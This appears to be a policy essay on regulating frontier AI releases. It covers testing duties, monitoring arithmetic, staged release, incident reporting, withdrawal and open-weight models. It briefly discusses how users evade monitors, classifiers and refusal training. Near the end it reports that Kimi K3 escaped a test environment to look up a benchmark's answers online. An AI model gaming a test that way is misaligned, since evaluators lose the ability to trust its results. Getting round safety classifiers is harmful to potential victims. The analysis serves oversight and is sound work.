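A law can easily require developers to test a model even when they do not fully know what it can do. They can run specified tests and report the results, including the doubtful ones, without anyone claiming that the model is safe. The direct cost is modest for companies that already test. A bigger problem is that if the government cannot block a release, developers lack the incentive that makes drug companies test so carefully. A developer that also writes its own test plan may write an easy one. A legislature can reduce this problem by having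 an agency set minimum tests and revise them often. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year, but even that may be too slow given how fast models change.

A duty to admit outside evaluators works best when tests are incomplete, because it becomes more valuable the less the developer knows. An evaluator who knows about water plants, for example, is useful when the developer does not. The duty also needs no pass mark, so no verifier has to decide whether p is below 1%. Compared with a duty to test, it requires more scarce staff and more weeks before release, and it carries a greater risk of spreading trade secrets and dangerous versions of models. The law also has to require evaluators to examine each major model before its release, because a yearly audit of paperwork or a report every six months would leave most releases unexamined.

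A regulator cannot certify that a model has no dangerous abilities, so a law can require models to pass tests only in a narrower sense than the comparison with drugs suggests. The regulator can forbid release, or limit it to trusted users, when tests find a named ability and the safeguards are too weak for it. It can also order a short pause when the results suggest danger but are inconclusive. Such a law would have given legal force to the kind of decision Anthropic made voluntarily about Mythos Preview. Officials will sometimes hold back a harmless model or pass a dangerous one, and legislators must decide in advance what happens when a pause ends. If the law allows release at that point, it also needs to provide some power to act afterwards, because a model with a hidden dangerous ability will by then be in use.

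## Whether a mistaken release can be corrected

Legislators who allow release after an inconclusive test are relying on somebody to notice a mistake later and undo it. If a developer can find a dangerous ability within days and switch it off before it does much damage, a test that misses half of such abilities is tolerable, and the burden of months of extra testing may outweigh the benefit. OpenAI's policy of learning from use depends on being able to correct mistakes this way. If nobody can undo the release, the test is the last chance to prevent the harm, and a regulator has reason to demand much more of it. Critics who compare AI with nuclear power have this case in mind.

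### How many cases come before a correction

Take a misuse that occurs once in ten million messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, it happens

1,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 100 times a day.

If monitoring catches 1% of cases, about 100 occur on average before the developer catches the first, which takes about a day. It can take longer, since the chance of catching none of the first 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

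More cases occur while the developer prepares a fix. Let d be the share of cases that monitoring catches, r the number of cases a day, and T the number of days the fix takes. The expected number of cases before the correction works is then about

1/d + r × T.

The total is 200 cases if the fix takes one day and 2,100 if it takes 20 days. If each case is a scam that costs its victim $500, the one-day fix limits the total loss to about $100,000. Holding back a popular model for a month to prevent that loss would probably cost society more.

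The same monitoring is nearly useless if a single case could kill thousands of people, because it has a 99% chance of missing the first one. Even a monitor that caught 90% of cases would have a 10% chance of missing it. The monitor would also have to catch the case before the attacker had what he needed, since finding the conversation a month later would help the police but not prevent the attack.

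A serious attack usually takes more than one message, so monitoring has more than one chance to detect it. If an attacker sends 50 incriminating messages and each has an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, at least one will do so about 40% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a way of disguising requests that gets past a monitor once will probably get past it again.

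### Opening access in steps

Staged release reduces the number of people who can misuse a model at first. If the developer opens the model to 1% of its usual traffic, the misuse in the example happens once a day instead of 100 times. But the developer still catches only 1% of cases, so about 100 occur before the first discovery, spread over 100 days. If the fix takes one day, the expected total falls only from 200 to 101.

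Most of the benefit therefore has to come from monitoring the small group more closely than anyone could monitor the whole public. If reviewers catch 20% of cases in the first stage, they will find the first after about five have occurred, on average. Closer monitoring also makes a lack of detected cases better evidence of safety. If one case occurs each day, a developer that catches 20% of them has only a 4% chance of seeing none in two weeks. A developer that catches 1% has an 87% chance of seeing none, and may then wrongly conclude that it is safe to move to the next stage. A law that required staged release without setting a standard for monitoring would do little except delay releases.

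Developers can also choose who gets access, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Vetted users are less likely to want to attack anybody, and the developer knows who they are if something goes wrong. Vetting does not protect against a thief with a partner's password, and it leaves out small organisations that may need help with their defences. It also stops working once somebody publishes an equally capable model.

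### Records and incident reports

A developer that keeps records of past conversations, rather than checking each message and then deleting it, can search them for earlier cases when it discovers a new kind of misuse. It can then close the accounts involved and perhaps warn the victims. But the records also contain customers' secrets. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes a compromise from September 2026, in which automated monitoring runs on business customers' own cloud systems and Anthropic analyses some data when there is substantial evidence of misuse. This protects confidentiality, but may make it harder for Anthropic to find past misuse that nobody recognised at the time.

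Incident reporting is supposed to alert officials to serious discoveries. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred (Mondaq, 2026). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours.

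If a model is misused 100 times a day, 300 cases occur within a 72-hour reporting deadline and 1,500 within a 15-day one. The shorter deadline would not necessarily prevent the other 1,200, because a developer that knows about the misuse can act before reporting it. A shorter deadline matters more when officials have to warn hospitals or banks, or when the developer is slow to act.

A more serious weakness is the definition of an incident. Three of the four kinds of incident in New York's law require that harm has already happened. The theft of a model's files counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report a theft if the thief had not yet used the files. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, can come before any harm. But the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident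 that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so criminals could use a model to rob a hundred small firms a day without the developer having to report it.

### Added safeguards and withdrawal

Once a developer knows about a misuse, it can try to block that misuse without withdrawing the model, as Anthropic did with the new classifier for Fable 5. The model still has the ability, and a determined user can keep trying to get past the block. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking therefore works much better if the developer also notices repeated blocked attempts and closes the account.

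Withdrawing a model is a more complete correction. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every customer on the day of the government's order in June, and three days after rolling out a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI began withdrawing it. But a developer cannot withdraw what the model has already produced, so an attacker who has obtained working exploit code still has it after losing access to the model.

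Withdrawal also does more harm as more people depend on the model. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, describes access to such systems as conditional infrastructure. Buying the same model through several cloud companies does not help when the order applies to its developer. A hospital that uses a model to repair its software would lose access at the same time as attackers, so officials may hesitate to act on weak evidence. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, which must have made the suspension easier to bear. A law could require developers to keep an older model ready as a substitute.

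### Models that nobody can recall

All these remedies assume that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access, update safeguards or withdraw the model. In the formula above, d falls close to zero and T has no limit.

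Refusal training remains as a safeguard, but users can often remove it easily, and some models rarely refuse to begin with. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The loss of control that comes with public weights also benefits users, who can keep their data private and rely on a model that no company or government can switch off. Businesses that lost access to Fable 5 in June may value that reliability.

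The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the danger before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. It made the model available on its own service on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's hacking ability had grown during training although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot removed security-related data at two stages of training, kept general coding tasks, and compared versions trained with and without that data. It gave each version a program, its source code and a short hint about a flaw, and allowed three attempts to take control of the program.

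*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for the version without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. The cuts removed 9.5 points of a 57.2-point rise, or about a sixth. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, concludes that filtering data slows the growth of hacking ability but does not stop it while general coding skill keeps improving. Anyone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material, and further training usually costs far less than the original training.

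The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." Moonshot also makes a good argument that public weights help defenders check old software that seldom gets a security review. But its aim doesn't account for the safeguards on leading models whose developers keep the weights private. Colville notes that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro refused none of its cybersecurity questions on safety grounds. An attacker who cannot get past Fable 5's classifiers may gain a great deal from a slightly weaker model without them.

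Estimates of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones depend on what researchers measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks for the date when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's overall score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks overall and hacking ability separately. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

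| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Overall score, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Overall score, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall score, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

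Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released, and the lag has since grown by a day for each day without a better open model. Closed developers' true lead may be longer than these figures, because they can use their best models privately before releasing them.

In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open models had advanced so far that the dispute over restricting Mythos no longer mattered. That was premature for hacking, where open models were still months behind. Defenders can use those months to repair their software, but the time may be short. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, another open model, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

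The size of the best open models provides some protection. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips, so most people who download the model cannot run it themselves. However, they can rent access from a company that can. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. A hosting company could watch for misuse, but an attacker could move to one that did not.

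Staged release helps most just before the weights become public. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American institutes tested it and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes could run only a limited set of tests. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August, after the planned date for the weights, for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

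### Monitoring in medicine

Medical regulators also have to find faults that appear only after approval. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, call the FDA's review before sale necessary but not sufficient for medical devices that use AI. Some of these devices give different results for the same scan or change as new data arrive. For some devices, they propose repeating the manufacturer's original tests, at longer and longer intervals if the results stay stable. For others, hospitals would report errors, including those that hurt nobody, to a shared registry.

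AI developers could benefit from copying the registry, because a record of harmless errors could warn them of a disaster, whereas reports under New York's law are mostly of disasters themselves. The lengthening intervals are less suitable for a general-purpose AI model, because outsiders may build better tools for it even if its files stay the same. A low score in March may therefore be a poor guide to what people can do with the model in September.

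The comparison with drugs and devices fails mainly for deliberate misuse. A hospital knows which patients received a drug or device and records what happened to them, and the patients want doctors to find the cause of any injury. Someone who uses an AI model to attack a hospital hides that use, and the victims may never learn of it. A jailbreak posted online also shows other people how to repeat the misuse, whereas one patient's side effect does not show anyone how to cause another. A manufacturer can also recall a faulty device, even if it does not recover every one.

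Monitoring is hard even with these advantages. According to Coleman and Pencina, the FDA has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to significantly expand its surveillance of devices. Until 2019, the public could not see many of the adverse events reported through one of its programmes.

### Replacing tests or supplementing them

The case for replacing tests before release with monitoring is strongest for hosted chat models and small, visible harms. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, after OpenAI's tests had failed to detect it, and the company could restore the old version. For failures of this kind, a regulator might reasonably accept a short test and require good monitoring.

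The case for relying on monitoring after release is much weaker for rare, grave misuse, and it fails for models with public weights, because the developer cannot monitor how people use them. Even when monitoring works well, it depends on tests. Anthropic could aim Fable 5's classifiers at hacking because tests had already shown how good its Mythos models were at it. Without those tests, its monitors would have had to detect an unfamiliar danger among ordinary requests for coding help.

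A law could require more testing as a release becomes harder to reverse. A developer might need only basic tests to open a hosted model to a few vetted users, and more thorough tests to open it to everyone. Before publishing the weights, it would have to show what the model could do after others had removed its safeguards and retrained it. Such a rule would be easier to enforce against American companies such as Amazon than against Moonshot. When the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, they could warn defenders about its capabilities but had no evident power to delay the release of its weights.
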